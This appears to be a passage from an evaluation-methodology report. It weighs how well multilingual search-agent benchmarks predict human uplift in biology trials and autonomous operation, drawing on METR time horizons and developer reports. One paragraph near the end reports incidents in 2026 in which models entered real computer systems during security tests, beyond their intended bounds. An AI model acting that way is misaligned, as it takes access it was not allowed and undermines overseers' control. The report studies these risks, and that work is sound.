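Lee and colleagues warn that testing with one harness may make it hard to separate a model's ability from the quality of its tools. Publishing a score for each harness is therefore better than picking one. Gemini 3.7 Flash's result on HyperBrowseComp would then be reported as 18% to 32% across three harnesses, with a note that the lowest figure includes 93 crashes.

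Suppose the multilingual benchmark on which the evaluator's model scored 40% has 400 questions, so the model got 160 right. The search records show that 12 of those answers came from leaked pages, and that 30 other runs crashed. The evaluator blocks the leaked pages and runs all 42 questions again. The model gets 7 of the 12 and 9 of the 30 right, for a total of 164, or 41%. With a second search tool and the same checks, it gets 47%. Its closed-book score is 6%.

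The evaluator could then write that the model answered 41% of the questions with one search tool and 47% with the other, each with a margin of error of about five points, and that it answered 6% from memory. The report should also give the date, the limits on searches and tokens, how often the model reached them, and any harness the evaluator tried and abandoned.

The highest score in the range matters most if the claim is that a model can't do something, because a user can choose the better tool. But the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. With enough questions, the evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing the harness that scores best on half of them and reporting its score on the other half.

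Even that score is not an upper limit on what a user could achieve, since users can try other tools or combine models. Aji and colleagues tested five models on HyperBrowseComp, each with its developer's own search tools. At least one of the five answered correctly on 42% of the questions, ten percentage points more than the best model alone, although a user would still have to work out which answer was right.

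## Comparing search ability with measured human uplift

Even a carefully checked agent score leaves out the person who would use the agent. Two of the multilingual benchmarks do include results for people. Native speakers attempted some of the questions and could use search engines but not language models.

### People and agents on the same questions

For K-BrowseComp, Lee and colleagues divided 30 of the human-written questions and 30 of the AI-agent-written ones among four Korean speakers. Each question got one attempt by one person, with a thirty-minute limit. For HyperBrowseComp, Aji and colleagues used ten questions in each of three languages. Their participants could give up after an hour, but some kept going much longer.

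| Questions | Number | Native speakers solved | Model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-BrowseComp, human-written | 30 | 1 | 15 (GPT-5.5) |
| K-BrowseComp, AI-written | 30 | 8 | 11 (GPT-5.5) |
| HyperBrowseComp, Indonesian | 10 | 6 | 3 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| HyperBrowseComp, Thai | 10 | 3 | 3 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| HyperBrowseComp, Vietnamese | 10 | 6 | 7 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

In total, GPT-5.5 solved 26 Korean questions, while the people solved 9. On HyperBrowseComp, the people solved 15 of 30 and Gemini solved 13.

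The time limit probably explains much of this difference. The Korean speakers ran out of time on 44 questions, after spending 22 hours on them. Half of the attempts on HyperBrowseComp took about 55 minutes or longer, so a thirty-minute limit would have cut them off too. The agent's main advantage on the questions people attempted there was speed. Gemini averaged about 18 minutes per question over the whole benchmark, while the people averaged 90 minutes on their sample.

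The choice of questions also matters. GPT-5.5 beat the Korean speakers by 15 to 1 on the human-written questions but only by 11 to 8 on the AI-written ones. The agent that wrote the second set kept a question only if two other models had failed it, so that set is hard for models by design. (With four people and 30 questions of each kind, neither ratio is precise.)

### Why these results don't measure uplift

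Nobody in either test worked with the agent. The tests covered only people without AI and the AI on its own.

In the HyperBrowseComp results, the people and Gemini both solved eight of the thirty questions, only the people solved another seven, and only Gemini solved another five. A person who always accepted Gemini's answer would have got 13 right, fewer than the 15 the people solved without it. Someone who could always tell which answer was right would have got 20. The uplift ratio would then be anywhere from 0.87 to 1.33, though people actually working with Gemini could fall outside that range, since the two might find something together that neither found alone.

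Native speakers are also the wrong comparison group for measuring how much an agent helps someone who can't read the language of the sources. If a German organ builder can't find the notes on the parish archive's website, the notes are hard to find. But the restorer in Lisbon, searching with a translation tool, would probably do worse than the German, so an agent could score below native speakers and still help the restorer a great deal. The more informative experiment would give the same questions to two groups of non-speakers, one with a translation tool and the other with an agent. Many translation tools now use language models, so the organisers would have to decide which ones the first group could use.

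Most uplift trials have been about biology. Two early ones came out in 2024: OpenAI's study with 100 participants, mentioned earlier, and one by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, a research institute. Both tested written planning and information gathering, with no laboratory work, so they are closer to a search benchmark than the later laboratory trial is. But models have improved so much since then that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

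### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of hands-on work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and had them work alone on five biology tasks for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science. Earlier public studies of hands-on work were rare and either short or very small, with ten participants at most.

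Seventy-six people were randomly assigned to the internet-only arm. They could use search engines, databases and videos, and could read forums but not post on them. Active Site blocked AI models on their devices and network, including the AI summaries above search results. The other 77 people had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being assigned to an arm.

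The organisers supplied a laboratory, materials and safety training, but no instructions. They gave participants a goal for each task, and participants had to work out how to reach it and which items they needed from a long stock list. The test therefore required them to find and judge information, as someone working without a teacher would have to. Participants could attempt a task as often as they liked, and the assessors didn't know which study arm each result came from.

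The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks. In the arm with AI models, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only arm (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). With so few successes, a small change in the counts would shift the ratio a lot. If two more people with AI had completed the tasks, it would have been 1.18.

The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Its designers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the internet-only arm's actual rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. The main result therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is not good evidence that the models made no difference.

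Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

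Multiplying the 1.42 by itself for each task in a project would overstate the uplift. Three tasks would give a ratio of nearly 3, but the same model's estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, probably because people who succeed at one task also tend to succeed at the others.

The clearest benefit was in growing cells, one of the core tasks. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the people with AI succeeded about six days earlier. Chance could explain the difference in success rates (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference.

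People with AI also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through. A separate analysis that accounted for how far each person got put the probability of a real benefit at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

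### How participants used the models

Participants in the AI arm did fewer web searches than those in the internet-only arm and used the models more than any single website. They made their first request for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other arm's. For that step, the models seem to have saved time without improving accuracy.

Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Two-fifths never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of every model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

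Experts and professional forecasters had expected a much larger effect. On average, they predicted that 12% of the internet-only arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as high.

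In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors describes the internet-only result as valuable in itself, because experts had disagreed about how well novices could do without AI and later trials can now compare their results with it. The co-author also warns that the trial covers only one kind of threat, a novice doing laboratory work, and may understate how much the models could help someone who had learned to use them well.

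### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), reached a very different result. Novices worked on a computer, answering biology questions and writing code. The tasks came from eight sets, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. The researchers were mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data for AI development, and SecureBio, which works on biological risk.

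Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, typically one task each under one condition.

Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares right answers with wrong ones. They also say that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Using those rounded figures,

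ratio of accuracies = 17 / 5 = 3.4

odds ratio = (17 / 83) / (5 / 95) ≈ 3.9

so 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, and the uplift in the sense used here is nearer 3.5. That is still a large effect.

The best-known of the eight sets is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in laboratory work. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while expert virologists using the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time.

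The small number of participants weakens this result more than the interval suggests. Ten people supplied the answers to most of the sets, and many answers from ten people are weaker evidence about novices in general than the same number from a hundred. Some participants had previously tested language models or written prompts for them. Participants also knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

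### Models that did better alone

The novices often did worse with AI than the AI did by itself. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% with AI, while the best model scored 49.2% alone. Copying that model's answers would have nearly doubled their score, but they couldn't have known in advance which model was best.

Participants lost marks partly because they trusted the models too little. About five in six tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Checking is normally a good habit, but a novice who can't judge an answer may replace a correct one with a wrong one.

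Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. The models had to answer in one go, while the novices could spend longer, consult several models and search the web. A few participants also found questions from the exam posted online, so the researchers stopped using it early. Leaked answers may have contributed to the novices' lead.

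### The task that came with its key paper

One of the eight sets, a long virology exercise, bears directly on search. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper on which the exercise was based, but not the models, which had to find suitable literature themselves. This was the only set on which AI didn't help. People with the internet alone scored 58.2%, and people with AI scored 53.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

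Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper turned a search task into a reading task. If so, finding the paper would have been much of the help the models could offer, and a search score would be relevant to uplift on similar tasks. In the organ example, every amateur would receive the builder's drawings before being asked for a repair plan.

The comparison can't establish this because the researchers didn't run the same exercise without the paper. The models might also have been more useful if they had received the paper. The researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions from the human version, and some models refused to help.

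Other results from the study suggest that finding information was not the main benefit. Nearly all participants used AI for research, but only a quarter said information retrieval was the most useful kind of help, and more chose explanations of concepts. Zhang and colleagues analysed the written answers and found that AI greatly increased the correction of major errors but did not significantly change how much independent research people did. They think error correction may explain more of the improvement than information gathering. The evidence is indirect, since a language model coded the answers and the estimate for error correction ranges from 6 to 67 percentage points.

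### Written answers and laboratory work

The two studies overlap in time and in many of the models they used. The table gives the main differences.

| | Active Site trial | Scale AI and SecureBio study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 10 and 47 |
| Work | hands-on laboratory tasks | written answers and code |
| Time | eight weeks | up to 13 hours per task |
| Success without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | about 5% accuracy |
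| Success with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | over 17% accuracy |
| Estimated ratio | 1.42 for a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) | 4.16, probably an odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) |

The most obvious explanation is that the tasks differ. A model can write an entire answer for the participant to submit, but in a laboratory the participant has to carry out the model's instructions, notice when something looks wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice.

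Some of the gap comes from how much room the baselines left for improvement. In the laboratory, 55% of the internet-only arm succeeded at growing cells, so even perfect help could not have raised that rate more than 1.8 times. From a baseline of 5% accuracy, the limit is 20 times. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, describes a puzzling example from one of Anthropic's uplift trials. The comparison group scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. The threshold makes sense only if scores could exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not specified that they could.

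### How much tacit knowledge matters

The Active Site result seemed to support the view that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing repeatedly. A search agent can find a written method but can't supply that practice. Professional researchers seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI a lot but got less help from it in the laboratory.

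Some details of the trial fit this explanation less well. The organisers expected novices to find growing cells difficult, because it depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. But more than half of the internet-only arm managed it without a teacher. Perhaps some tacit knowledge is easier to acquire than experts assume, especially from videos.

Before the trial, Ho and Berg argued that sceptics may exaggerate the importance of physical skill. The term "tacit knowledge" also covers knowing what to try when an experiment fails, and a model can help with some of that in writing. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warning biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a safeguard. They argue that the simplest kind of misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio and draw on about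 sixty years of combined laboratory experience, but that experience can't show how many novices would succeed.

### Wrong advice in the Active Site trial

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November 2026, offers a different explanation for the trial's low success rates. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with their notebooks. They concentrated on a task in which participants first chose what to use from a set of supplied materials, a choice they could make entirely on a computer.

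The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right materials. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, and some then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore

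12 / 56 ≈ 21% on the original count

12 / 29 ≈ 41% on the new count

so the hands-on work was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed.

Completing this task was the only one of the 22 steps on which the internet-only arm did better. The models may have misled some people, but the difference could also be due to chance.

If all 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who did choose correctly may have been more capable in general, and some of the others might have failed in the lab anyway.

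Participants in the computer-based study lost marks by doubting good answers, and some in the laboratory followed bad ones. A novice has trouble avoiding both mistakes because the models' wrong answers can sound as convincing as their right ones. Better search would help novices avoid these mistakes only if it also made the advice more reliable.

The reanalysis's most important finding for assessing current models is that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They also handle badly written prompts better, so a user needs less skill to get good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. The original result still shows what happened with mid-2025 models, but the ratio of 1.42 is not a safe estimate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

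### What biology benchmarks had predicted

The trial also tests how well benchmark scores predict uplift. Ho and Berg examined the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025, just before the trial began. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models were quickly reaching the top scores on most of these benchmarks. Ho and Berg thought a low score was good evidence of low risk, but a high score was hard to interpret because the tests leave out much of the real work.

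Some questions in LAB-Bench, an earlier version of LABBench2, give the model a published laboratory procedure with a deliberately added mistake, which it has to find. A real user could look up the correct version, so a model that searches well might be more useful to them than one that spots errors well. These questions measure only the ability to spot errors.

Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative. Its questions often include pictures and were meant to have answers that aren't on the internet. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took it.

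That model was available to the AI arm of the Active Site trial. The models had appeared to outperform most experts on a test designed to measure practical laboratory help, yet novices who used them did only modestly better than novices who didn't. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language. A novice might not know what to ask, or might not recognise when an answer is incomplete.

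If such a test could overstate uplift, an evaluator should expect BrowseComp's general-knowledge questions to predict uplift even less well. On a different task, the test could instead understate uplift. The computer-based study found a large uplift on the Virology Capabilities Test itself, so the benchmark was a good guide to how much a model helps people answer similar written questions.

Biology benchmarks have kept getting less useful for comparing models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and found that many questions no longer do. Recent gains have come mainly on the hard questions, which the researchers expect to be more relevant to real risks. An average over all the questions can hide those gains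 because scores on the easy ones barely change.

### Trials with newer models

Laboratory trials can also overstate or understate uplift. Ho and Berg expected them to overstate it if the tasks were too simple or the organisers supplied equipment that a real actor would have to obtain. Active Site supplied such equipment and split the work into separate tasks. A trial could understate uplift because a determined person might work for longer than eight weeks and try harder than a paid volunteer.

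The METR post proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to help check the benchmarks used in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The post describes money as a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy. Several new models came out during the eight weeks of the first trial.

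In their November reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. Smaller tests have continued, such as Anthropic's chemistry trial with Mythos 5, but that trial was far too small to replace one on the scale of Active Site's.

Past results are not yet enough to predict the uplift from a model that scores 90% on BrowseComp. Both large studies used models from mid-2025, so they provide almost no evidence about how uplift changes as search scores rise. They also found very different ratios with much the same models. A formula based only on a model's search score would predict the same uplift for answering a written question as for eight weeks of laboratory work.

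## What search scores show about autonomous operation

A search benchmark is more like an autonomy evaluation than like an uplift trial, because the agent works without a person. Neither a high score nor a low one directly shows whether a model could run a long project by itself, although some of the mistakes that spoil a search would also spoil longer work.

### Searching compared with running a project

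Suppose the restorer in Lisbon asks an agent to manage the whole organ restoration. The agent has to find the builder's notes, order leather, hire a carpenter and have the instrument playing by Easter. To find the notes, it must plan its searches, recover when one turns up nothing useful, keep track of what it has found and recognise when it has enough. It needs the same abilities for the rest of the project.

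But ordering leather also takes an account and money, and it has effects outside the agent's notes. The supplier may try to sell a worse hide at a higher price. If the agent orders the wrong thickness, somebody has to pay for it, while a useless search wastes a few seconds. There is also no answer key for how a restored organ should sound. K-BrowseComp's rules exclude most of these difficulties. Lee and colleagues barred questions that need a login, a payment or a membership, and they required every question to have exactly one answer.

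Even a search that takes hours may not count as a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of looking for needles in a haystack of ten million words, which many people could divide among themselves and finish quickly. METR is more interested in work like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. In 140 of K-BrowseComp's 300 human-written questions, the clues are independent, so several agents could look them up at once. The other 160 are more like long work because the solver needs each finding to make the next search, though they are still short.

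### How searches fail

Lee and colleagues read failed runs and sorted the errors into nine types. An AI agent wrote the benchmark's separate set of 100 questions to target eight of these types. It labelled each question with the failures the question had caused in two smaller models, and some questions have more than one label.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | AI-written questions with this label |
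|---|---|---|
| Unfinished run | the agent gives no valid final answer | not targeted |
| Poor first direction | broad queries turn up no candidates | 1 |
| Hidden evidence | the agent can't get past a difficult page structure | 14 |
| Lost link between sources | the agent fails to connect facts on different sites | 13 |
| Misread table or record | the agent takes the wrong value from the right place | 59 |
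| Wrong choice of result | the agent has the evidence but follows another lead | 6 |
| Unresolved name | a rare or old spelling defeats the agent | 8 |
| Clues not all applied | the candidate fits only some of the clues | 21 |
| Faulty reasoning | the agent miscounts or compares wrongly | 13 |

The counts partly reflect which failures the question-writing agent could easily provoke, so they don't reliably show how common each type is in ordinary searches. Among runs that had already turned up relevant evidence, Lee and colleagues identify the dominant types as unfinished runs, lost links, wrong choices and failures to apply all the clues. They give no frequencies for the human-written questions but describe three patterns in detail.

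One failure is committing early to a wrong candidate. A question required the solver to identify a television drama and then find a song on its soundtrack. The agent started with the song's lyrics and settled on the wrong drama, *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*. It then searched only among facts about that drama and treated the clues it hadn't checked as satisfied, so the song it submitted from that drama, "Trapped Heart", looked well supported.

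How much harm early commitment would do in a long task depends on how soon evidence of the mistake appears. An agent that chooses the wrong software library often gets an error message within seconds. One that has mistaken the organ's builder might order the leather and commission new pipes before anyone noticed they didn't fit. The benchmark gives the agent no such warnings, so early commitment may be less of a problem in programming than the failed searches suggest, and more harmful in work where feedback comes late.

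In another pattern, the agent finds the evidence but never combines it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about a K-pop group, with clues about a competition before the group's debut, the members' nationalities and its albums. The correct answer was Ladies' Code, but the agent looked up the clues separately, applied them to different groups and answered Winner, which didn't fit the clue about albums.

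The agent failed a baseball question in a similar way. It correctly identified the pitcher and found records of his 2026 games, but it never put the games in a table to find the one where the opposing team had the highest batting average. It answered 14 May instead of 8 May.

This failure would break any task in which one decision has to meet several conditions. The organ's leather must be thin enough, affordable and available before Easter, and three searches could each find a different hide that meets only one condition. The failure is probably the easiest of the three patterns to fix from outside the model, since a harness can make the agent keep a table of candidates and conditions.

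Agents also use search results for parts of a question they don't fit. One question asked for the start of the second verse of a university's song. To identify the university, the agent had to find the year a drama's actress won an award, then use that year to find the region of a political attack, where the university was located. The agent never identified the region. It put the remaining clues into one broad query and returned a plausible line from the wrong university's song.

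In unsupervised work, mix-ups are the most worrying of the three errors, because every fact can be correct and every action can appear to succeed. If an agent paid the carpenter's invoice into the leather supplier's account, the invoice and the account would both be real and the payment would go through. On a benchmark, such a mix-up loses one mark, like any other wrong answer.

Some failures are more basic. Kanana, a Korean model, often produced garbled text or search commands that the harness couldn't process, so Lee and colleagues have no score for it. These errors would stop almost any autonomous task, but only with that harness, and a developer might fix them without making the model any better at research.

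### Wrong answers took more searches

Agents usually searched more on the questions they got wrong, within a limit of ten searches per question.

| Model | Correct runs | Average searches | Wrong runs | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 137 | 7.09 | 163 | 9.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90 | 7.47 | 210 | 9.80 |
| GLM-5.1 | 92 | 8.23 | 208 | 9.38 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70 | 5.20 | 230 | 8.10 |
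| HyperCLOVA X | 7 | 6.71 | 293 | 6.84 |
| A.X-4.0 | 16 | 2.38 | 284 | 1.43 |

GPT-5.5 spent about 61% of its searches on questions it went on to get wrong. Harder questions would produce this pattern even in an agent with excellent judgement, because an agent can stop once it finds a convincing answer but keeps searching until it reaches the limit if it finds nothing. The pattern therefore isn't evidence that searching more made GPT-5.5 less accurate. Lee and colleagues also caution that it doesn't show that ten searches were enough, and the small test of a larger limit, described earlier, left out the strongest models.

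By contrast, A.X-4.0, another Korean model, averaged fewer than two searches when it was wrong. In one run, it put most of the clues about a historical figure into a single query, considered several of the names that came up and then abstained from answering. Continuing the search might have helped there, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro continued almost to the limit and was still wrong 210 times.

For autonomy, what an agent does when it runs out of searches matters more than the number of searches. If it reports that it is stuck, its user has a chance to help. If it submits a guess instead, the user loses that chance, and in a longer task the agent may build on the guess. As mentioned earlier, GPT-5.5 is more inclined to guess than to give up.

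### METR's time horizons

METR measures autonomy more directly, with tasks that take skilled people anything from minutes to many hours. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do the tasks, records how long they take and then runs each agent six times on every task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. (The agent itself is usually several times faster than a person.) METR fits a curve that can be written as

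P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data, with 95% ranges in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
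| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

For Opus 4.6, the two horizons give a β of about 0.59. If the agent did ten independent 70-minute tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, it would complete all ten only 11% of the time. But on the resulting curve, it has about a 50% chance of completing a single task of the same total length. One possible reason is that an agent can notice and repair its own mistakes during a long task. Another is that success depends heavily on the particular task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed on another third. A 50% horizon of twelve hours therefore doesn't mean that a given twelve-hour project has a 50% chance of success.

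Search scores and time horizons have risen together. Opus 4.6, for example, did much better than Opus 4.5 on BrowseComp, and its 50% horizon was more than twice as long. But newer models tend to be better at most things, so this is weak evidence that a search score can predict autonomy. Comparing models of the same generation would be more useful, because it would show whether the better searchers also have longer horizons.

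ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that METR's time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though their doubling time changed by less than 10%. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

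In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models do worse where judgement matters. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Search benchmarks can't reveal this weakness, because someone has already decided what is worth finding and how to recognise it.

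### Research work inside AI companies

Developers also report how well agents do the work of in-house researchers. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

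OpenAI reported again in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The October figures are still lower than METR's tests might suggest. METR's curve for the older Opus 4.6 gives about a 60% chance of success on a six-hour task, compared with OpenAI's 35% for tasks of roughly that length. The models and tasks differ, and METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, with complete instructions and automatic marking. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and puts the gap with METR at a factor of 33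 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. However, its METR lengths are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, which may account for part of the gap.

The Rundown AI also reports an estimate from Anthropic that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, with a person supervising, and Claude produced some of the ratings behind the estimate. METR separately found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.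 Faster research doesn't require autonomous agents, because a person who delegates twenty small jobs a day and checks each one could speed up a great deal.

The most direct evidence of autonomous operation came by accident, when models entered real computer systems during security tests. Several developers disclosed such incidents in 2026. One such case disproves a claim that a model can't act outside a test, whatever it scores on a search benchmark. It is much weaker evidence about how reliably the model could do this again, or whether it could keep a project going for weeks. The incidents also raise the question of whether a model stays within its limits when it could cross them, which can't be settled by measuring ability. After its own incident in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

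### Low scores and high scores

A model with a low foreign-language search score may still be able to act alone. GPT-5.5 answered fewer than half of K-BrowseComp's human-written questions, but an agent repairing software may never need a Korean web page. METR says that agents are faster than people partly because they have less to look up, so poor searching probably hinders them less than it would a person. A tight search limit or a badly matched harness can also lower the score. And an agent working on a real project can do things the benchmark rules out, such as writing to someone who knows the answer.

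A low score raises concerns about the agent's reliability if the patterns that Lee and colleagues describe appear in the run records. An agent that confuses two universities may also confuse two suppliers, in any language. The evaluator should still check whether the agent makes the same mistakes in English. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely trouble with the language than a general inability to keep track of things.

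A high search score doesn't show that a model can act alone. Finding information was already only one component of the 2023 autonomy tests, and an agent can excel at it without being able to negotiate a price or notice that a project is no longer worth finishing. A high score does remove one reason to doubt a model. If evaluators judged that a model couldn't work unsupervised because it lost track of its findings, and a new version does well on questions with many dependent steps, they should repeat the autonomy tests.

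### When searching is the limiting step

Sometimes an agent can do everything a task requires once it knows how. Suppose the organ is in a small Korean town, and moving it for repair needs a permit from the county heritage office. The procedure appears only in Korean, on a page that search engines cover badly. If the agent finds the procedure 40% of the time and then completes the application correctly 80% of the time,

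P(permit) = 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%

Raising the chance of finding the procedure to 90% would raise the result to 72%, while perfect form-filling with the same poor searching would raise it only to 40%. Searching is the limiting step here, so a Korean search benchmark would be more relevant than METR's software tasks.

It would still be an imperfect guide. Only four of K-BrowseComp's human-written questions concern the economy or public policy, and GPT-5.5 answered one of them correctly. It answered 14 of the 35 questions about schools, colleges and exams, which also tend to involve institutions' own pages. An official procedure may also have exceptions, or an out-of-date version on another page, so the agent has to find the rule that applies to this organ on this date. Using the equivalent rule from another county's website would be the same kind of error as quoting the wrong university's song.

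The formula also holds only if the agent gets one attempt. If the office returns a faulty application with a note about what is missing, an agent that searches poorly can learn the procedure from its mistakes and may get the permit after two or three tries. If the office instead charges a fee for each application or bars rejected applicants from reapplying for a year, the first search matters much more.

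## Designing a search test closer to the risk

No public benchmark closely resembles the Korean permit search, let alone a hazardous search. An evaluator who finds the published scores too far removed from the risk can build a small test from harmless questions that are hard for the same reasons as the hazardous ones. If the concern is technical documents in a language the user can't read, the evaluator could ask people who know no German about German organ workshops and measure how much an agent helps them.

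### Choosing a harmless stand-in

A harmless stand-in from the same field as the dangerous subject can still mislead. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the amount and kind of public information on the two may differ. A model's knowledge of them may therefore differ too, and it won't necessarily be weaker on the dangerous subject. For a search test, information on the stand-in should be as hard to find as information on the dangerous subject. Experts can describe that difficulty with four features.

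| Feature | What experts record | Organ example |
|---|---|---|
| Source type | reports, manuals, theses, notebooks or databases | workshop notebooks and a trade journal |
| Age | decade, and whether the text is a scan | 1890 to 1910, scanned |
| Language | language of the text, and how specialised its terms are | German, with many trade terms |
| Indexing | share of documents that a search for the exact title finds | 3 in 10 |

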